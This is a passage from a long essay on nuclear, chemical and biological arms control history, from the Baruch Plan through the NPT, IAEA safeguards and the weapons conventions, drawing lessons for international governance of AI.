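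Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, states would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each state would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. States would discuss how to check compliance only after the ban was in force. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946) and thought it was meant to draw attention away from inspection.

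Either proposal could have left one country at a disadvantage if it had collapsed halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would still have had all its bombs and would also have known where the Soviet uranium was. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secret uranium deposits and its secret scientific progress, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had no bombs after three months and no way of telling whether the Soviet Union was building one. The United States could have rebuilt its own fairly quickly, since it would have kept its factories and experts, but Soviet leaders would have had no way of checking whether it was doing so.

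The American arsenal was much smaller than almost anyone thought. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had about seven bombs in January 1946, when one military plan assumed 196. Truman was visibly shocked by the real number in 1947. The United States would therefore have given up less by destroying its bombs than it seemed at the time. Its real lead was in factories and practical knowledge, which would have been much harder to give up in three months.

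Neither side changed its position. The commission decided by majority, and at the end of December it voted ten to none to endorse a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the commission's working committee had been unable to agree on the words "by veto or otherwise" in a passage about punishing violators. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

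### Was it Baruch's fault?

An editors' note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* quotes Wallace's charge that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had "created the impasse". Wallace also argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved. Acheson made a similar criticism, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that Baruch wasted the talks on a point with no strategic value.

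Historians disagree about how much Baruch changed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says he largely adopted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan as his own, with one major change, on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe think he made it considerably more hawkish, partly by demanding an early survey of Soviet resources. They also mention the historian Shane Maddock, who believes Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. But the Acheson–Lilienthal report had already dealt with uranium first and the American bombs later. Pravda's first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan focused on the United States being able to go on making bombs during most of the transition, which the earlier report also allowed. A more tactful delegate would have caused less offence, but the main Soviet objection would have remained.

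### Stalin's bomb and the American monopoly

A second explanation is that the United States would not give up its monopoly. American troops were going home while the Soviet army was still in Europe, and officials in Washington saw the bomb as making up the difference. Many also expected the United States to stay ahead for years. According to the Department of Energy's history, officials never considered giving way on the order of the steps.

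A concession might not have worked. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection. This was only one conversation, but Stalin had also launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech.

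*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center commentary by the historian David Holloway on documents from Stalin's files, quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. If that was part of Stalin's reasoning, his decision to build a bomb was partly a response to the American monopoly, so the two are not competing explanations for the plan's failure. Gromyko's view does not prove that no American offer could have succeeded, because nobody ever offered Stalin early American disarmament and we do not know how he would have responded.

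### Soviet fear of inspection

Stalin also had good reasons to keep foreigners out. The United States could have used a list of Soviet atomic sites to choose targets, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice. The transparency–security trade-off was therefore severe, and international ownership did little to ease it. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign mine managers instead of inspectors, along with geologists who had a permanent right to resurvey any region.

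The Soviet position on inspection softened, at least in public. In August 1946 Gromyko told the commission that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946). In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested proposing permanent control with "special inspection bodies", and Stalin approved. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Skobeltsyn had just warned Molotov that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway cautions that Molotov and Stalin may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

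Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, and they think better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Vladislav Zubok, a historian they cite, gives more weight to chance. He speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, while Truman and Stalin were in charge, a better delegate or a compromise on the veto would not have been enough.

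### Asking a rival to renounce first

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, and both refused. The advantages were also hard to exchange in equal steps, because the Americans could hand over bombs a few at a time, but the Soviet Union could not take back a secret once it had revealed it.

Simultaneous disarmament became possible only when both sides had bombs. United Nations records show that in a later General Assembly debate, a delegate told the Soviet representative, Andrei Vyshinsky, that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at the same moment. The UN commission would declare when each stage was over. This was fairer than the order of steps in Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union had already seen that commission vote ten to none for an American plan.

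This history gives the pessimistic argument some support, but less than the plan's failure suggests. The United States refused to disarm first but did not rule out disarming later, though whether it would have kept its side of the bargain is unknown. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had in the plan by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. A government that expects a refusal risks little by making a generous offer. Still, less than a year after Hiroshima, the official policy of the world's strongest state was to put its atomic industry under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe take this as evidence that governments will seriously consider radical proposals when a technology frightens them enough.

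Zaidi and Dafoe see several reasons why AI would be harder to control than atomic energy. Private companies develop most of it, it is already worth a great deal to the economy, and no AI disaster has made the danger as vivid as Hiroshima did. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

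States could settle who disarms first more easily if they agreed on a limit before anyone had the dangerous system, although the leading state would still be giving up its lead. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed something like this for the atomic bomb in 1944, a year before the first test, when he urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Roosevelt came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. Serious work on international control began only after Hiroshima, largely because so few people had been allowed to know about the bomb.

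## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states keep nuclear weapons

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have left no country with nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, only tried to stop more states from getting them, and let the states that already had them keep them.

### The bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

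Non-nuclear members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The five nuclear states promise not to hand over weapons or, in the words of Article I in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make them. In return, all members get a right to civilian nuclear technology and, under Article VI, promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

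Article VI only requires members to negotiate on disarmament, and it sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the negotiations must also reach a conclusion, but its advisory opinions are not binding. Non-nuclear members had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due to run for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for commitments that included a ban on nuclear tests. States signed a test ban treaty the following year, but it has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

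The bargain also benefited countries without nuclear weapons. A country with no plans to build a bomb gave up very little by signing, and its neighbours promised not to build one either. The NPT now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

### Why enrichment and reprocessing are the narrow points

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to about 4%, while bombs typically use about 90%. Plants usually enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, tubes that spin so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them.

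A country that enriches uranium to 4% in a civilian plant has already done most of the work of enriching it to 90% for a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and at 4% only 24 remain for every one. By the standard formula for separation work, a plant whose waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 has done about two-thirds of the work for a bomb when it reaches 4%, and more than nine-tenths when it reaches 20%.

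Plutonium forms inside any uranium reactor, but it comes out mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Separating it, which is called reprocessing, requires a chemical plant with thick walls and remote handling equipment. Most countries with nuclear power have neither enrichment nor reprocessing plants, because they can buy fuel abroad. Inspectors and suppliers can therefore concentrate on a few sites.

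### Inspectors and suppliers

Inspections start with bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count the fuel rods, weigh the containers and take samples. For powders and liquids they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) over each period:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be zero, apart from measurement error. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues that these values should be about one-eighth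 as large, because a skilled designer needs much less material.

Bookkeeping works well at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can number and film, but badly at a large reprocessing plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can be up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A bomb's worth could then disappear every five weeks without the books looking wrong. Seals, cameras and permanently stationed inspectors make up for some of this.

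Bookkeeping also misses whatever a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that some 140 states have brought into force. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. The five nuclear-weapon states have much lighter obligations. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's findings for them covered only "selected facilities", under agreements they had volunteered for.

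Supplier controls apply before there is anything to inspect. The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material will be under inspection. In 1974 a group of exporters published a list of the items that trigger this rule. The same year, India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even under inspection. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added controls on dual-use goods such as high-strength steel, carbon fibre and precision machine tools.

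The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty and no inspectors of its own, and each member government licenses its own companies. The group has also made exceptions to its rules for political reasons. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear facilities under inspection.

### How many states got the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are nine today. By the usual counts, about thirty states have explored nuclear weapons, fewer than twenty seriously tried to build them, and ten succeeded. Six had the bomb by the time the NPT opened for signature, counting Israel, which has never admitted having it. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa followed, and South Africa later disarmed.

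Kennedy's number makes the treaty look better than it should, because he was arguing for a test ban and many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one. Still, a net increase of three nuclear-armed states in 58 years is small, given that the technology is now 80 years old and many more countries could master it.

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six uranium bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was isolated and feared the Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola. By the end of 1989 the Cubans were leaving, and President F. W. de Klerk, who was about to negotiate the end of white rule, decided to scrap the bombs. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 but did not reveal until 1993 that it had built them. IAEA inspectors then compared the production records with the remaining uranium. South Africa gave up its bombs when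 the danger that had justified them was disappearing and isolation was doing it serious harm, so the case is little evidence of how a state that still feels threatened would act.

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. It could not launch them because Moscow controlled the codes, but it might have gained control in time. In return for Ukraine joining the NPT, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, and any government considering disarmament now has to take that into account.

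### India, Pakistan, North Korea and the Khan network

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, so they did not break it by building bombs. India objected that the treaty divided the world permanently into nuclear haves and have-nots. It tested once in 1974 and again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

North Korea is a more serious failure because it did join, in 1985. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations in 1992, and in 2003 it announced its withdrawal, which the treaty permits on three months' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. A member state can therefore build up its nuclear industry with the civilian help that members receive, and then leave.

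The worst breach of the supplier controls came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It bought ordinary-looking components separately, had others made in countries with weak export laws, such as Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003, after American and British intelligence had traced a cargo of thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, the ship's German owner diverted it to Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

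The network showed that secret designs eventually leak and that a private group can get round export controls. But Libya, which had bought centrifuges and warhead drawings, had not managed to run them on any scale and was still years away from a bomb. Controls on equipment and materials can therefore delay a state long after the knowledge has escaped, which gives other governments time to intervene.

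### Guarantees and threats

Some of the states best able to build a nuclear weapon have had little need for one because a nuclear-armed ally protects them. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 "umbrella" states that rely on such protection, including Germany, Japan and South Korea.

South Korea's case suggests how much the guarantee matters. It began secret work on a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn a division of troops. Washington persuaded France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant and warned Seoul that the whole alliance was at risk, and South Korea backed down. American threats did more than the treaty to stop South Korea, and the same was true of Taiwan, which had ratified the NPT in 1970 but kept pursuing a weapons option until the United States pressured it to stop, first in the 1970s and again in 1988.

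Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and started inspecting each other's nuclear sites in the early 1990s, before either had joined the NPT. Sweden abandoned an advanced weapons programme and signed the treaty in 1968 without a formal American security guarantee, so guarantees cannot explain every case. Most of the treaty's members never had the industry to build a bomb anyway.

The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because the states most willing to join were often those least interested in nuclear weapons. It probably helped most by giving other governments grounds to act. The treaty allows reactors and enrichment plants, but hiding one from inspectors is a violation, and a violation makes it easier to win other countries' support for sanctions.

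Force has had mixed results. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have not been allowed into the damaged sites since, and cannot verify what happened to Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium. Before the strikes the IAEA estimated that stock at about 440 kg, enough by the agency's own measure for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran insists that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens to attack. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and demanded that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential.

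This is a particularly bad case of the transparency–security trade-off. Iran may well be hiding something, but fear of being bombed would alone give it a reason to keep inspectors out. In November 2026, its members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

### The state of disarmament

The United States once had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 40,000. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, estimates that the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each today, and notes that no other nuclear-armed state has negotiated limits on its arsenal. Both countries kept enough warheads to destroy each other, so they mostly gave up weapons they could spare.

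The table gives the military stockpiles estimated by SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. It leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First test | Position under the NPT | Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,400 |
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 |
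| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 60 |

The world has 12,187 nuclear warheads, including retired ones. Of these, 9,745 are not retired, about 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 are deployed with missiles and aircraft. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that the overall total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and that new warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled. All nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals.

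New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, counting each bomber as one, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), the president of the UN General Assembly pointed out that strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. Russia offered to respect the old limits for another year, but Kimball wrote in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China.

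Perkovich attributes some of the trouble to domestic politics. American presidents usually need their generals' support to get a treaty through the Senate, and they win it by funding other weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, himself a hawk, complained that the SALT talks were serving to "sandbag the Congress" into more military spending. A new agreement would also have to account for China, which says it will not join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American one.

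The NPT's members meet every five years or so to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. But the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about almost everything else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, leaving a call for "constructive dialogue". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked an agreement on improving the review procedure.

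Many non-nuclear states had given up on this process years earlier and written their own treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017 and which took effect in 2021, bans the weapons for its members. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the parties condemned the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons but, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

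Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports the prohibition treaty, observes that states have been joining that treaty along much the same trajectory as they once joined the NPT, though in smaller numbers. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the five nuclear states that joined the NPT could keep their weapons, while the prohibition treaty asks them to give those weapons up. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were in the NPT from the start, and France and China joined in 1992. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that opponents also object that the prohibition treaty could undermine the NPT, although so far no state has left the NPT because of it.

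### Keeping the weapons and stopping their spread

Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, calls the 2026 conference a monument to nuclear complacency. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the NPT with a central role in preventing proliferation but finds that disarmament has been far harder. They can both be right. None of the five states has disarmed in the 58 years since the treaty opened for signature, and the large reductions after the Cold War have stopped, which is strong evidence for pessimism about elimination. But the record suggests that the spread of nuclear weapons is not inevitable. Scharre and Lamberth count limits on nuclear proliferation among the most successful arms control agreements, despite the violations.

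Critics of the five argue that disarmament and non-proliferation are connected, and that other states will not accept the inequality forever. They may turn out to be right, but proliferation was also slow in the 1980s, when the arsenals were at their largest. The strongest states have had a selfish reason to police the treaty, since every new nuclear power reduces their advantage. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and pressure from the United States and others stopped South Africa from going ahead. Non-proliferation can work even if nobody can compel the most powerful states, because those states enforce it on others.

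Non-proliferation is therefore easier to imagine for AI than elimination, and some people have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. But a frontier model is easier to pass on than a bomb, because a thief who stole a finished model would already have the part that is hardest to make, while one who stole a warhead design would still need the uranium. Limiting the spread could keep a powerful model away from a group planning an engineered pandemic, but it would not stop the leading states from losing control of a model in their own data centres.

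## Chemical and biological weapons, which powerful states agreed to give up

The United States and Russia have kept their nuclear arsenals, but together they have destroyed about 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under a treaty that almost every country has joined. Both have also renounced biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly kept making them. This disproves the simplest form of the pessimistic argument, that powerful states never give up a weapon they have. It is harder to say whether they would give up a weapon they value, because their officials may have thought chemical and biological weapons were not worth keeping.

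### Gas in two world wars

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let about 150 tonnes of chlorine drift into the Allied trenches. An 1899 declaration had banned shells designed solely to spread poison gas, but it didn't cover cylinders. Britain replied with its own chlorine at Loos five months later, and the wind blew some of it back over British troops. By the usual estimates, gas injured more than a million people during the war and killed about 90,000, roughly one in a hundred of the soldiers who died. More than half of those killed by gas were Russians, who got good masks late.

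The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war, but not making or storing them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

In the Second World War the main armies all had gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, notes that President Roosevelt firmly opposed using it except as a deterrent, while his administration expanded the American stockpile faster than any administration before or since. Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent unknown to the Allies, but Hitler's experts wrongly told him that the Allies probably had it too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his planners to study "in cold blood"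 a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate.

Moral revulsion cannot have been the main restraint on a German government that was murdering millions of people with gas in its death camps. Italy used gas against Ethiopia, and Japan used it against China, neither of which could retaliate with gas. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Nixon in 1969 that no country had ever started using gas against an enemy that had it. Restraint based on fear of retaliation depends on both sides keeping the weapon, so it could not by itself lead to elimination.

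### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans possession as well as use and makes no exception for retaliation. Members must declare their stockpiles and weapons factories and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Checking that nobody makes new weapons is harder, because civilian industry uses many of the same chemicals. Phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, is used to make plastics. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, said that private companies accounted for 99% of the phosgene moving around the United States and the armed forces for the rest.

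The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists. The first contains sarin, mustard gas and others with almost no civilian use, and a member may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as testing masks. The second contains ingredients such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas, and companies must declare plants that handle more than a set amount of them. The third contains bulk chemicals such as phosgene, for which the threshold is much higher. Inspectors routinely visit some of the declared plants to check that the declarations are accurate.

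A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. To soften the transparency–security trade-off, the rules let the host cover equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to rooms chosen at random. The host also has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. The United States still passed a law allowing the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

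States were slow to destroy their declared chemical weapons, but they finished. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Russia finished in 2017. The United States had ten years, needed two extensions, and destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023 at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) announced the same day that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304.34 tonnes in all. The convention has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

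### Gas attacks since the bans

Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. In March 1988 it killed up to 5,000 people in a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iran had little or no gas to retaliate with. The UN Security Council condemned chemical warfare but imposed no penalty, and the United States kept supplying Iraq with intelligence. UN inspectors destroyed the stockpile only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

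Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2013, when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400, and President Obama threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and gave up the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. But it had not declared everything. International investigators later found that the government carried out further attacks with sarin and chlorine, including one that killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The United States launched missiles at Syria twice in response, and in 2021 the members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

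Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, according to Britain, its agents used Novichok, an undeclared nerve agent, on a former Russian spy living in England. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories over this attack and the fatal poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024.

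In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine, and of using tear gas there to force soldiers out of their positions. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from the front but has not assigned blame, and Russia denies using chemical weapons. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. The American army used it in much the same way in Vietnam. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote that combining tear gas with lethal weapons there had "made it easier to kill the enemy".

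These violations are good evidence that the convention has not eliminated chemical weapons, since inspectors can count only what a state declares or what someone else finds. They are much weaker evidence that the ban has failed to limit the weapons' use. Armies released more than 100,000 tonnes of gas in the First World War, and no war since has come close to that amount. Russia's war in Ukraine is the largest in Europe since 1945, yet the reports of Russian chemical weapons use there mostly concern tear gas, which is far less deadly than the nerve agents the Soviet Union once stockpiled for such a war.

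The consequences also depended on the violator's strength. Obama threatened to bomb Syria, but nobody threatened to bomb Russia, which faced sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023. This supports the premise that nobody can compel the most powerful states. It also means that something other than force must explain the large reductions in the American and Russian stockpiles.

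### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. No treaty required this, and he did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. His government discussed its reasons with unusual frankness in papers that have since been declassified.

The National Security Council staff thought that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They were hard to control and their effects hard to predict, so an army could not be sure of confining a disease even to a large target. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and they were too slow for retaliation. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told the meeting a week before the announcement that an infection might take two weeks to show and a counterattack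 another two weeks.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile and the option of making more. Wheeler pointed out that the programme cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that a factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days but would need two or three years to reopen if it closed. But he also said the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear response, which rather weakened the case for keeping germs, and he admitted that the military felt less strongly about them than about gas. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying more bluntly that the United States would never use germs and would respond with nuclear weapons if someone else did.

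Part of Laird's reason for giving up biological weapons was to protect chemical weapons, which were more useful and which he considered necessary for deterrence. He called it "a bad trap" to discuss the two together, because people who opposed germ warfare also ended up opposing gas. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified documents, records that he had already told his staff that summer to stop using one term for both. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* then abolished the joint term and kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation.

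Public opinion mattered too. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site for nerve gas in Utah, and Congress was asking questions. The National Security Council staff considered the political damage from keeping a full biological arsenal "unacceptable". Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, presented his decisions as major steps towards disarmament. In a written statement that day, he warned that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", but in the private meeting he had talked more about public relations.

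### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and with American and Soviet support it became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, making and storing these weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member can complain to the Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States can each veto an investigation.

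The Soviet Union was one of the three governments in charge of the treaty's paperwork, and it started a much larger secret programme soon after signing. It created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, to work alongside the military laboratories. Ken Alibek, its deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s. The programme had dozens of sites, including a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have produced some 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war had broken out.

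In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, looked into the case in the 1980s and found the official story plausible. In 1992 he was able to take a team to the city, and they found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Until then, even a deadly accident in a large city had not given outsiders enough evidence to prove a violation.

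A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories. American officials still believe that Russia has an offensive programme.

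In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, which would have required states to declare important laboratories and admit visitors to check the declarations, and would have let investigators follow up suspicions. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the visits would probably miss a secret programme while exposing its own biological defences and its drug companies' trade secrets. American officials also had another reason for secrecy, since some of their defence projects were close to what the convention banned. In one, a team had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same.

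Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this history well. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, so inspectors would have to look closely at much legitimate work, and the United States expected to lose more secrets than it would learn. But the Soviet programme is the better known part of this history, and it shows how badly a ban can fail when detection is unlikely.

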